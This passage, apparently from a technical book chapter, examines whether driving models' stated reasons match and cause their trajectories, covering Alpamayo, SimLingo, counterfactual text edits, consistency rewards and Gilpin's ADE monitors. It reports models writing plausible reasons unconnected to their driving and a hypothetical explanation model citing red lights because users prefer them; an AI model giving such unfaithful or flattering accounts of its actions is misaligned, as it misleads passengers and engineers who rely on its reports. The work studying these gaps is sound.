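Free-text explanations are hard to grade because the model can write any sentence. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) replaced free text with a list of 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" and "obstacles on the left lane". Its dataset, BDD-OIA, has 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets. For each clip, online workers marked which reasons applied and which of four actions were possible: moving forward, stopping or slowing, going left, and going right.

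The network takes the last frame of a clip, detects objects and selects ten that seem relevant to the action. It then predicts the actions and reasons together. Training minimizes

action error + *λ* × reason error

where *λ* sets the importance of the reasons. With *λ* = 0, the network ignored the reasons and scored 0.675 for actions on the F1 scale. With *λ* = 1, it scored 0.734. The gain was largest for going left, from 0.419 to 0.630. There were fewer examples of possible left and right moves, so the reasons probably supplied information that the action labels alone did not.

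This is good evidence that reasons can be useful training data, but the network only labeled still images, so the result isn't evidence of safer driving. Its predicted reasons scored only 0.422, so the network often predicted a possible action along with wrong or incomplete reasons.

Selecting particular objects also did little to improve the network's reasons. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ten selected objects with ten random ones, the score for reasons fell only from 0.422 to 0.413. If the network outputs "stop" and "obstacle: person" and selects a pedestrian, an engineer can't assume that the pedestrian led to either output.

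*VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same dataset but generates the text before the decision. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, describes the detected objects, and a second network uses the images and descriptions to choose an action. An attribution method related to Grad-CAM then picks the description that contributed most. In one scene where the network chose to stop, the method picked the description of a pedestrian crossing in front of the car rather than an incorrect description of a parked car. The text is an input to the decision, but the choice of which description mattered is only as reliable as the attribution method.

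### Questions, answers and trajectories as text

A single stated reason doesn't show whether a network misunderstood the scene or drew the wrong conclusion from it. *DriveLM* (2023) instead uses linked questions about perception, prediction and planning, for both recorded drives and CARLA, a driving simulator. For the woman by the van, a network might have to identify her, then answer that she will cross, then answer that the car should brake. An engineer can look for the first wrong answer, much as they would look for the first error in a modular car's log.

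However, a model's answers may have no connection with its driving. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that reports a red light while planning to accelerate. Testing only the answers wouldn't reveal this mismatch.

Waymo's *EMMA* (2024) gives all its outputs as plain text, including answers to questions, detected objects, road layout and the coordinates of the planned trajectory. It is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and takes camera images as input. It can also use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing intermediate steps before its answer. Because the model generates text piece by piece, the coordinates can depend on the reasoning before them, though the order alone doesn't prove that they do.

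Generating a trajectory piece by piece is also slow. It took 222 milliseconds in NVIDIA's tests of another model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), while a separate trajectory decoder took about 9 milliseconds.

### Reasons from a program that drives

SimLingo, developed at the British self-driving company Wayve, takes one camera image, the car's speed and navigation instructions as input. It first writes a commentary on what the car should do and why, then predicts its path and speed.

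The reasons it trains on are better founded than those in BDD-X. The examples come from a rule-based program that drives in CARLA with access to the simulator's exact data. When the program slows for a vehicle, its calculation identifies that vehicle, and Renz and colleagues use this to write the reason. Simpler rules based on the car's movement fill in other parts of the commentary, such as whether the car is starting from a stop.

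Many of the reasons therefore explain why the program that produced the driving acted as it did. SimLingo learns to reproduce that program's actions and the accompanying sentences, so the reasons it writes may not be why it acted. It could brake because of a shadow and still write the sentence that the program would have produced.

The researchers tested SimLingo on 220 short simulated routes. They also trained versions without some or all of the language tasks, with these results:

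| Language training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 ± 1.5 | 64.7% ± 3.2 |
| Commentary | 84.6 ± 0.4 | 65.0% ± 0.6 |
| Commentary and questions | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 64.9% ± 2.2 |
| Commentary, questions and instructions | 85.1 ± 1.0 | 67.3% ± 2.1 |

Learning to explain itself neither helped nor harmed the model's driving. Renz and colleagues also report no statistically significant improvement when the model generated the commentary before the trajectory, and suggest that an improvement may require different training data.

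Instructions had a slightly better effect. The researchers simulated several possible futures for the same image, each with its own instruction, such as changing lanes or driving toward a traffic cone. Because the image is the same each time, the network has to use the words to choose the right future. SimLingo followed 73% of such instructions, while a version trained only on ordinary navigation commands followed fewer than 30%. This shows that a person's words can change SimLingo's trajectory, but it doesn't show that the model's own commentary does.

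Wayve had already presented LINGO-2, a model that combines driving and language, in 2024. Renz and colleagues cite LINGO-2 and work by the self-driving company Nuro as engineering that could let language models run in real time on a car. SimLingo has driven only in simulation.

### Short causal chains in Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA went back to reasons for real driving, but tried to remove some of the weaknesses of earlier datasets. *Alpamayo-R1* criticizes vague advice such as "be cautious", irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and reasons based on events that hadn't happened yet. Its own dataset, with 700,000 video segments, uses short explanations called Chains of Causation. Human labelers wrote them as follows:

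1. Find the moment of decision, usually half a second before the car starts to change its behavior.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment and list what could influence the decision.
3. Watch the next six seconds and choose the car's first decision from a fixed list, which has seven choices for speed and eight for steering.
4. Write a sentence that explains the decision using only the causes listed in step 2.

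A labeler could give the woman by the van as the reason only if they could see her step out before the decision to brake.

People labeled only about a tenth of the data. Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 labeled the rest, using the video and the car's recorded movement. NVIDIA also had GPT-5 evaluate the labels by answering true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. These evaluations matched human ones 92% of the time. The structured sentences scored more than twice as high on causal links as free-form ones.

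The procedure prevents labelers from citing future events, but they still know what the car did. Someone who has seen the car brake will look for a reason to brake, and may choose one the driver wasn't responding to. The Chains of Causation are therefore still guesses, though more careful ones than the reasons in BDD-X.

The model takes images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion, and writes a sentence of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A separate decoder then uses the images, motion and sentence to produce a trajectory for about six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 to write the sentence. A car moving at 12 m/s travels 0.84 meters while the model writes. That delay is acceptable if the sentence improves the driving, but hard to justify if the sentence only describes it.

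### Whether the reasoning improved the driving

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same recordings to output only trajectories. Each version produced six trajectories per scene, and the researchers measured how far the best one was from the human driver's path. In difficult scenes, the average distance fell from 0.994 meters without reasoning to 0.868 meters with it, an improvement of about 12%.

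A third version wrote a short list of maneuvers, such as "gentle decelerate", without reasons. It reached 0.928 meters, so about half of the improvement may have come from naming the maneuver rather than explaining it. The pattern was less consistent in ordinary scenes. In one comparison, naming maneuvers made the trajectories slightly worse, while full reasoning made them slightly better.

These were open-loop tests. NVIDIA also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes where other road users repeated their recorded movements.

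| Measure | Trajectory only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| Same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The paper's summary describes the second row as a 25% reduction in close encounters. But one percentage point is less than one of the 75 scenes, and the ranges overlap almost completely. The evidence that reasoning helped the car stay on the road is stronger. The last row gives no reason to think that reasoning made the car much better at avoiding collisions.

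### Rewarding good reasons

Training Alpamayo-R1 to imitate the labels didn't ensure that its sentences matched its trajectories. In one example, the sentence described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned trajectory kept the car stopped. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with rewards for several aspects of the output.

One reward came from another AI model, which graded each sentence from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labeled reason. A consistency reward was 1 if the maneuver described in the sentence matched the planned trajectory in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A safety reward penalized dangerous trajectories.

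| Training | Grade for reasoning | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the model was rewarded only for its reasoning, the sentences it wrote improved but matched its trajectories less often. A developer who judged the model by those sentences would have wrongly thought it had become easier to understand.

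The consistency reward fixed much of this, but it checks only whether the stated maneuver matches the car's actual one. If the car brakes and the sentence is "braking for the pedestrian", the score is 1 even if something else made the network brake. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the reasons are true.

### Models available in 2026

By late 2026, outside researchers could download several of these models and test them. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran four, and found that the connection between words and driving was often weak. The models pass their reasoning to the planner in different ways:

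| Model | Text | How it produces a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Several steps of reasoning | The same network continues from the text with codes for movements |
| ORION | Several rounds of questions and answers | A separate planner receives a list of numbers from the language model, not the text |
| Alpamayo-R1 | One sentence | A separate decoder uses the language model's processing of the scene and sentence |
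| Alpamayo-1.5 | One sentence | The same design as Alpamayo-R1, with further training |

According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, added reinforcement learning. But NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1 already includes reinforcement learning, so the released model appears to differ from the paper's best version. The consistency scores of 0.83 and 0.85 may not apply to the released model, so a developer who downloads it should measure its consistency again.

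NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle with Alpamayo-R1 in city traffic and reports that it handled complex situations without human intervention. In one drive, it generated an appropriate explanation as it stopped at a red light and then turned when the light went green. The account gives no distance or number of trips, so it shows that the model can run in a real car but provides little evidence of how safely it drives.

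### What the sentence offers a passenger

A passenger can't run these tests and has to judge the car partly by the reasons it gives. Kim and colleagues expected passengers to find a spoken reason more convenient than a replay of an attention map. They also argued that a rationalization could help people accept a self-driving car but would be less useful for understanding what causes its behavior. Someone who hears only plausible reasons may feel comfortable without being able to tell when the car is about to make a mistake.

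A wrong explanation could make passengers trust a car too little or too much. If the car correctly brakes for a pedestrian but announces a red light, a passenger who sees no light may lose confidence in a car that is driving well. *A Survey of Explainable AI* describes a more dangerous hypothetical case, in which a faulty car stops whenever it rains. A separate explanation model has learned to cite red lights because users prefer that explanation, so the passenger keeps trusting a car that needs repair. Training an explanation model on passengers' ratings could produce this result even if nobody intends to deceive them.

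The judges in Kim and colleagues' study rated sentences and didn't ride in a car, so their ratings can't show how much such errors would change passengers' behavior. An experiment on reliance would need to keep the driving the same, vary only the explanation, and record whether people intervened when they should have.

With weak alignment, the judges rated 93.5% of the descriptions correct but only 66% of the reasons. This suggests that a passenger who heard every reason would hear about one with an error every 40 seconds, if the car took three or four actions in that time, as in BDD-X. Later models may do better, but a passenger can usually feel that the car is slowing down and needs the sentence mainly to learn why.

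## Whether the words match the driving

A driving model's sentence can contradict its trajectory, or match it and still give the wrong reason. An engineer therefore has to ask whether the text is true of the scene, whether it agrees with the trajectory, and whether it causes the trajectory. The answers can differ even for the same sentence:

| What happens after "yield to the pedestrian" | True | Agrees | Causes |
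|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is crossing, and the car keeps its speed | Yes | No | No |
| A pedestrian is crossing, and the car slows only for the brake lights ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody is there, and the car slows because of the text | No | Yes | Yes |

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains how text can agree with a trajectory without causing it. Some networks compute both from the same image features, and the trajectory never depends on the text. People can check whether the text is true by comparing it with the images, and whether it agrees with the trajectory by comparing the two. To check whether the text caused the trajectory, they have to change something and run the model again.

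### Checking truth and agreement by hand

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They chose the outputs for variety, so the results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary driving.

The annotators first judged each text without seeing the trajectory. They accepted it only if it was accurate, recommended a safe maneuver and gave a reason that supported the maneuver. Fifty texts failed, 43 of them because the images didn't support a claim. One described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. The annotators accepted 40 of 52 texts about following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

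The trajectory carried out the stated maneuver for 74 of the 100 accepted texts, so only about half of the 150 outputs passed both checks.

Manalu and colleagues found even less agreement in texts that stated a move to the left or right. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

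The Alpamayo figures, which are no better than chance, may exaggerate the problem. Suppose the text is "nudge left" and the road bends gently to the right, with a radius of 500 meters. After 60 meters, a car that follows its lane is 3.6 meters to the right of the straight line it started on. If it also moves half a meter left within the lane, it has done what the text describes, but it still ends up 3.1 meters to the right of that line. Yu and colleagues avoided this by comparing trajectories with the lane.

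### Editing the text

To test for cause, researchers can change the text and leave everything else alone. Manalu and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Run the model on a scene and save its text and trajectory.
2. Rewrite the text so that it calls for a different maneuver.
3. Replace the original text with the new one, and let the model produce a trajectory from the same images, past motion and random seed.
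4. Measure the average distance between the new and original trajectories.
5. Do the same with a paraphrase of the original text, and subtract the result.

effect = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

The subtraction is necessary because a network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone.

Consider again the woman stepping out from behind a van. The model writes "brake for the pedestrian" and plans to brake at 3 m/s² from 12 m/s. An engineer changes the text to "the road is clear, keep the current speed". Over four seconds, the trajectories for braking and for holding speed are 8 meters apart on average. If a paraphrase moves the trajectory by 0.2 meters, the possible results include these:

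| Change after the edit | Effect | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0 m | The new meaning made no difference in this scene |
| 8 m, to holding speed | 7.8 m | The text determined the car's speed |
| 3 m, to the left | 2.8 m | The text has an influence, but not the one its meaning implies |

An effect of zero wouldn't prove that the text never matters, because the images still show the woman and a good planner should rely on them over a false sentence. A large effect would make the text a better explanation, but it would also mean one wrong sentence could make the car hit her.

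This kind of test comes from research on language models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two such studies. Lanham and colleagues cut written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and Turpin and colleagues shifted answers by up to 36% with cues that the reasoning didn't mention. For driving, Song and colleagues compared models trained with and without reasoning, but Manalu and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether a trained model uses the reasoning it writes.

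The researchers tested four finished models on 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, using three random seeds. Besides rewriting the text, they deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted a decision from another scene, or negated the decision with a fixed template. The table gives the average effect in meters. The last column shows how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

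| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
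| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing AutoVLA's and ORION's text affected their driving more than changing its meaning did. Yet AutoVLA's trajectories nearly always matched its stated direction, so such agreement is poor evidence that the text caused the driving.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of the text moved its trajectory by about half a meter or more, while deleting the text moved it hardly more than paraphrasing it did. The model apparently plans much the same trajectory without the text, but contradictory text can shift that trajectory.

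Manalu and colleagues describe the connection as weak, because even the largest effect was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without cameras loses almost everything it needs to drive. The distances also don't show whether the car moved in the direction the new text called for.

### Removing the object

The other test changes the scene instead of the text. If the model writes that it is braking for the woman by the van, the engineer erases her from every camera image and, unlike in the deletion tests for heat maps, fills the gap with a realistic background. The model then writes a new text and plans a new trajectory.

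| New text | New trajectory | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the woman | No longer brakes | Both depended on her, but the text may not have caused the braking |
| Omits the woman | Still brakes | The car was also braking for something else, such as the van |
| Still mentions her | No longer brakes | The trajectory depended on her, but the text doesn't follow the images |
| Still mentions her | Still brakes | Neither depended on her, or the edit left a trace such as her shadow |

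The first result is the most reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the text causes the braking or the network just produces both. The engineer would also need to edit the text to find out.

Manalu and colleagues prepared 157 object removals for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each object had appeared as a reason in that model's own output. An image editor removed the object along with its shadows and reflections, and people checked the results. In a trial of the editor, five annotators rated its images 4.61 out of 5 on average.

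None of the new texts described the removed object as present, which is good evidence that the objects in these texts came from the images rather than from habit. But the new trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

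### Why results for the same model differ

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs reached a more favorable conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. In the CARLA simulator, they replaced the model's text while the car was on an empty road. False text about a pedestrian shortened the distance the car planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 meters, and false text about another car shortened it by 0.39 meters. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 meters. The effect accumulated when the car kept driving with the false text. After 5.9 seconds, it had traveled 15 meters less than normal with the text about a pedestrian and 20 meters less with the text about another car.

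They call the text "strongly causal". By a rough calculation, if a shift of 0.37 meters after two seconds came from steady braking, it would average about 1.3 meters over Alpamayo's full 6.4-second trajectory. That is only about twice the 0.64 meters Manalu and colleagues measured, so the two papers differ more in how they describe the effect than in how large they found it to be.

The setting may explain the rest. Alpamayo was trained on real recordings, and Nguyen and colleagues think the unfamiliar simulated images weakened its vision, so they treat their figures as upper bounds. An empty road also has no obstacles to counteract the text's influence. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictory texts left Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory completely unchanged, but that experiment used only one scene.

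In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the speed changes ORION stated matched its trajectory in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in as few as 13%, partly because it kept generating instructions to brake after the car had slowed to a crawl. ORION's text does influence its trajectory, but the meaning of the words has little to do with it. Text that ORION had written while braking shortened its planned distance by 0.437 meters, the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.846.

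*Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows another limit on what Alpamayo-1.5's text can explain. Across 1,181 ordinary driving clips, the model wrote only 258 different texts. One sentence about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead appeared in 245 clips, with planned distances from 10 to 208 meters. In 36.9% of clips, the text also appeared in another clip where the car made the opposite plan about whether to stop. Even if such a sentence influences the trajectory, other information must determine much of what the car does. The researchers also found that deliberately altered images could change the trajectory without changing a word of the text, and concluded that safety monitors must check the trajectory directly.

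### Training the text and trajectory to match

The reward in *WorkDrive* (2026) depends on whether the trajectory fits the model's declared maneuver, as NVIDIA's consistency reward for Alpamayo-R1 does. *WorkDrive* judges the fit by the trajectory's curvature.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that such rewards aren't enough, because a text can name the right maneuver and still give a false or unconnected reason for it. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, meaning reasoning that improves the driving. When they compared 200 outputs from before and after Alpamayo's reinforcement learning, the trajectories had often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or worsened.

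They trained a separate planner that writes a description of the scene, a justification and a maneuver, and then produces a trajectory. A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of these statements is true:

- The description fits the image.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The maneuver follows from the justification.
- The trajectory carries out the maneuver.
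- The trajectory carries out the justification.

The critic was trained on 40,000 examples labeled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, some of which contained deliberate contradictions. In a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority vote of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The critic's overall accuracy on new examples was 87%.

The planner then practiced on about 100,000 driving scenes. Apart from a term for correct formatting, its reward was

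reward = −(average trajectory error) + Σ log *c*ₖ

where *c*ₖ is the critic's probability for check *k*. Suppose the planner writes that it will brake for a cyclist. If the trajectory brakes, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, and their logarithms sum to −0.31. If the trajectory speeds up instead, the last two might fall to 0.2 and 0.3, and the sum to −3.02. The contradiction then costs as much reward as 2.7 meters of trajectory error.

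The researchers trained the planner on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. They compared it with versions that had learned only by imitation or from other rewards.

| Training | Average trajectory error | Judged consistent overall |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for text that helps predict the correct trajectory | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
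| Reward based on swapping texts | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Reward for resembling reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with the reward for accurate trajectories, but also raised average error by 15 centimeters. It scored higher than the reward for reference reasoning on whether the trajectory carried out the justification (71.1% against 64.8%), but lower on whether the description fitted the image (69.2% against 76.9%).

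Neither result shows that the text causes the trajectory. The planner can earn the reward by changing its trajectory to fit the text or by changing the text to fit a trajectory it would have planned anyway. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check while computing its trajectory without using the text. They didn't test for this by editing the trained planner's text. Gemini also judged the final outputs, so the planner may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini's standards.

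The researchers then used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner's trajectory responded appropriately in 31.8% of them, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. The text and trajectory both responded to the hazard and matched each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three.

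### Adjusting how strongly the text steers

If a model's text is often wrong, making the trajectory follow it more closely could make the driving worse. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, therefore adjust the text's influence without retraining Alpamayo-1.5. The model builds a trajectory in several small steps. At each one, their method computes the next change with the text and without it, then combines them:

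change = change without text + *w* × (change with text − change without text)

With *w* = 0 the text has no influence, and with *w* = 1 the model works as usual. If a step would move the endpoint 3 meters left with the text and 1 meter left without it, *w* = 0.5 moves it 2 meters left. A small additional program, trained on 120 scenes, chooses *w* at each step.

The table compares this method with fixed values of *w* in a simulator built from real drives. Trajectory error comes from recorded scenes and is relative to the usual model. The other columns come from 300 scenes in which the model controlled the car. A scene counts as passed if the car neither caused a collision nor left the road.

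| Influence of the text | Trajectory error | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.3% | 243 | 21 |
| Half | −10.3% | 254 | 10 |
| Full | 0 | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | −16.5% | 262 | 7 |

Without the text, the trajectories were slightly closer to the human drivers', but the car caused more collisions. This suggests the text helps in some situations and misleads in others. But each scene was run only once, so some of the differences in the last two columns may be due to chance.

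The method improves the driving but not the explanation, because a sentence the car displays may now have little effect on what the car does. But the method already computes each step with and without the text. If developers logged both versions, they could see how far the text moved each trajectory, which they can't learn from the text alone.

### Whether text is useful without being the cause

A developer could use a model's text as a warning sign even if the text has no influence on the trajectory, just as a fuel gauge is useful even though it doesn't affect the fuel level.

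Yu and colleagues provide a direct test. Among the 100 outputs with accepted texts, 7 of the 26 trajectories that contradicted the text were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that agreed with it (3%). A developer who inspected only the contradictions would have found seven of the nine unsafe trajectories by checking about a quarter of the total. Inspecting contradictions works whether or not the text causes the trajectory.

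This check would work less well in a moving car. People had already removed the unreliable third of the texts, which an automatic monitor would have to do itself. Finding contradictions automatically is also difficult. When Yu and colleagues gave four AI models only the text and the trajectory's coordinates, the models had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62. Adding lane information raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82, but false alarms remained common.

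Text without a contradiction is a weaker guide. Feng and colleagues found that a language model that saw only Alpamayo's text predicted correctly in 84.3% of clips whether the car planned to stop, compared with 75.5% for always guessing that it wouldn't. The developer already has the trajectory, so the text is valuable mainly for the reason it gives. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between trajectory error and how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene, so a developer can't assume that the model with the best answers drives best.

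The reply therefore holds for choosing which recordings to inspect, but not for deciding what to repair. If a car swerves because of a shadow and its text gives a cyclist as the reason, adding more cyclists to the training data probably won't stop it from swerving again.

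## Finding which part of the system failed

A driving model's own explanation is weak evidence of what needs repair. If the driving system is modular, engineers can instead search the log for the first wrong output. This works well when one part has clearly failed, but the fault may lie in how the parts interact.

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) distinguishes local failures, such as a detector missing a pedestrian, from failures of communication between parts. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of failed communication in Autoware, an open-source driving system. A simulated car got stuck in front of an uphill ramp because the planner was receiving the lidar's unfiltered points as well as the finished list of objects, and it treated the points from the ramp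 as an obstacle. Object recognition was not responsible.

The Tempe crash involved both a local failure and failed communication, though Gilpin attributes it to failed communication. The system mislabeled the woman, which was a local failure. It also discarded her tracking history whenever her label changed, which was a flaw in how classification and prediction worked together.

### Monitors that give reasons

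Gilpin's method, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), has three steps:

1. A program translates each part's output into simple statements, such as "this object is moving".
2. A monitor for each part checks the statements against hand-written rules of common sense. It judges the output reasonable or unreasonable and lists its reasons. For example, a person crossing the street is reasonable, but a street light crossing the street is not, because heavy inanimate objects can't move.
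3. If the monitors' conclusions conflict, a program called the synthesizer decides which part to trust.

The synthesizer uses a ranked list of priorities. For a car, these are the passenger's safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first, with rules that amount to:

threat = large AND moving AND near the car

passenger safe = steady speed and direction AND no threat

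The synthesizer expands "passenger safe" into an argument tree, which contains every statement it has to check. An engineer can trace a conclusion back through the tree to the facts behind it, or remove a fact and see whether the conclusion changes.

Gilpin tried ADE on a reconstruction of the Tempe crash in the CARLA simulator, using a simplified car with three parts:

| Part | Output | Monitor's judgment |
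|---|---|---|
| Vision | Vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, all in the same place | Unreasonable; discount it |
| Lidar | Large moving object | Reasonable; avoid the object |
| Tactics (brakes, steering and power) | Moving fast and straight for the last ten seconds | Reasonable; proceed |

The object the lidar detected met all three conditions for a threat, so the passenger wasn't safe. The synthesizer therefore gave the lidar's output priority over the vision system's and recommended veering and slowing down. It still used one fact from the vision system, that something was there.

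The reconstruction makes the conflict between the camera and the lidar clearer than it was in the real car. Gilpin wrote the changing vision labels into the scenario herself. She also altered the lidar data to reflect the bicycle's length, because CARLA couldn't simulate a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. She based her account of the crash on the NTSB's preliminary report. According to the final report, nearly all the changing labels came from the lidar, so the real car didn't have inconsistent camera labels to weigh against consistent lidar data. A monitor might still have detected that the label of one steadily tracked object kept changing, but it would have had to find that conflict within a single part's output.

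The synthesizer's advice is also questionable, because its explanations can be no better than the hand-written rules behind them. Its explanation here, that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly, reflects a rule against sudden stops at high speed. But the real car didn't need to stop suddenly. When its radar first detected the woman, 107 meters ahead, steady braking at about 1.8 m/s² would have been enough.

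Gilpin also tested ADE on 18,538 labeled objects from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. The labels had already been checked by hand, so she added errors by giving half the objects in each frame a wrong label or a slightly wrong size. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| How ADE handled conflicts | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported every part's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
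| Always preferred one part | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Gave priority to threatening objects | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Weighing the reasons clearly helped, but random errors may be easier to detect than real ones. In one example, Gilpin relabeled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and ADE flagged the cone as too tall. A real detector is more likely to confuse objects of similar size, such as a pedestrian and a cyclist, and a rule about height wouldn't catch that mistake. Engineers also have to write the rules and set the priorities by hand.

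Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, a short paper on the same method, raises the further problem that more than one course of action may have a convincing explanation. She suggests simulating the consequences of each to see which is least bad. Engineers can similarly use simulation after a crash to find out which errors mattered.

### Replaying a crash with one change

A monitor can show that an output was unreasonable, but not that it caused the crash. To test whether it did, an engineer replaces the output with the correct one, reruns the rest of the software and checks whether the crash still happens. If it doesn't, the crash depended on that error.

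An error may have mattered even if correcting it alone doesn't prevent the crash. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian, and a faulty filter would have deleted her from the object list even if the detector had found her. Correcting either part alone wouldn't change the outcome, so the engineer has to correct both.

Correcting a later part can also hide an earlier error. If an engineer gives the planner the pedestrian's true path, the car will probably brake, whether the mistake began in the prediction software or in the label it received. The engineer should therefore also try correcting only the label, to see whether the software then predicts the right path.

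The replay has to be a simulation rather than a playback, because once the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, it is in a different place and the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would see.

The next table applies this test to Tempe. It contains reasoning from the NTSB's description of the software, not the results of a replay.

| Change | What would probably have happened | Crash avoided? |
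|---|---|---|
| Correct label ("pedestrian") throughout | The software predicts the crossing from her measured velocity and brakes early | Probably |
| Tracking history kept, labels still wrong | The path stays wrong, as it did during the second or so when the label stayed "bicycle" | Probably not |
| No action suppression | The software detects the emergency too late to stop, so it sounds an alert and slows gradually | No |
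| No action suppression, and hard braking allowed even if it can only soften the crash | The car hits her at about 35 mph instead of 39 | No |
| The same, with the jerk limit raised from 5 to 20 m/s³ | The car hits her at about 24 mph | No |

The last two speeds assume that the car begins braking 22 meters away and that its deceleration rises to 7 m/s² as fast as the jerk limit allows.

Removing action suppression alone would have achieved little, because another rule reserved hard braking for crashes that the car could still prevent. Changing only that rule wouldn't have helped much either, since suppression would have left just 0.2 seconds for braking. An engineer who tried one change at a time could easily miss that both rules had to change together.

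We can't rank these causes from Uber's rerun of the crash, because Uber tested all the changes together. Testing the five main changes separately would take five reruns, and testing every combination would take 2⁵ = 32.

Engineers could also start with the new software and undo one change at a time, which can give a different answer. If the correct label was enough to prevent the crash, undoing any one of the other changes would make no difference, even if some of them would be essential when the label was wrong.

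### Searching for the faulty module automatically

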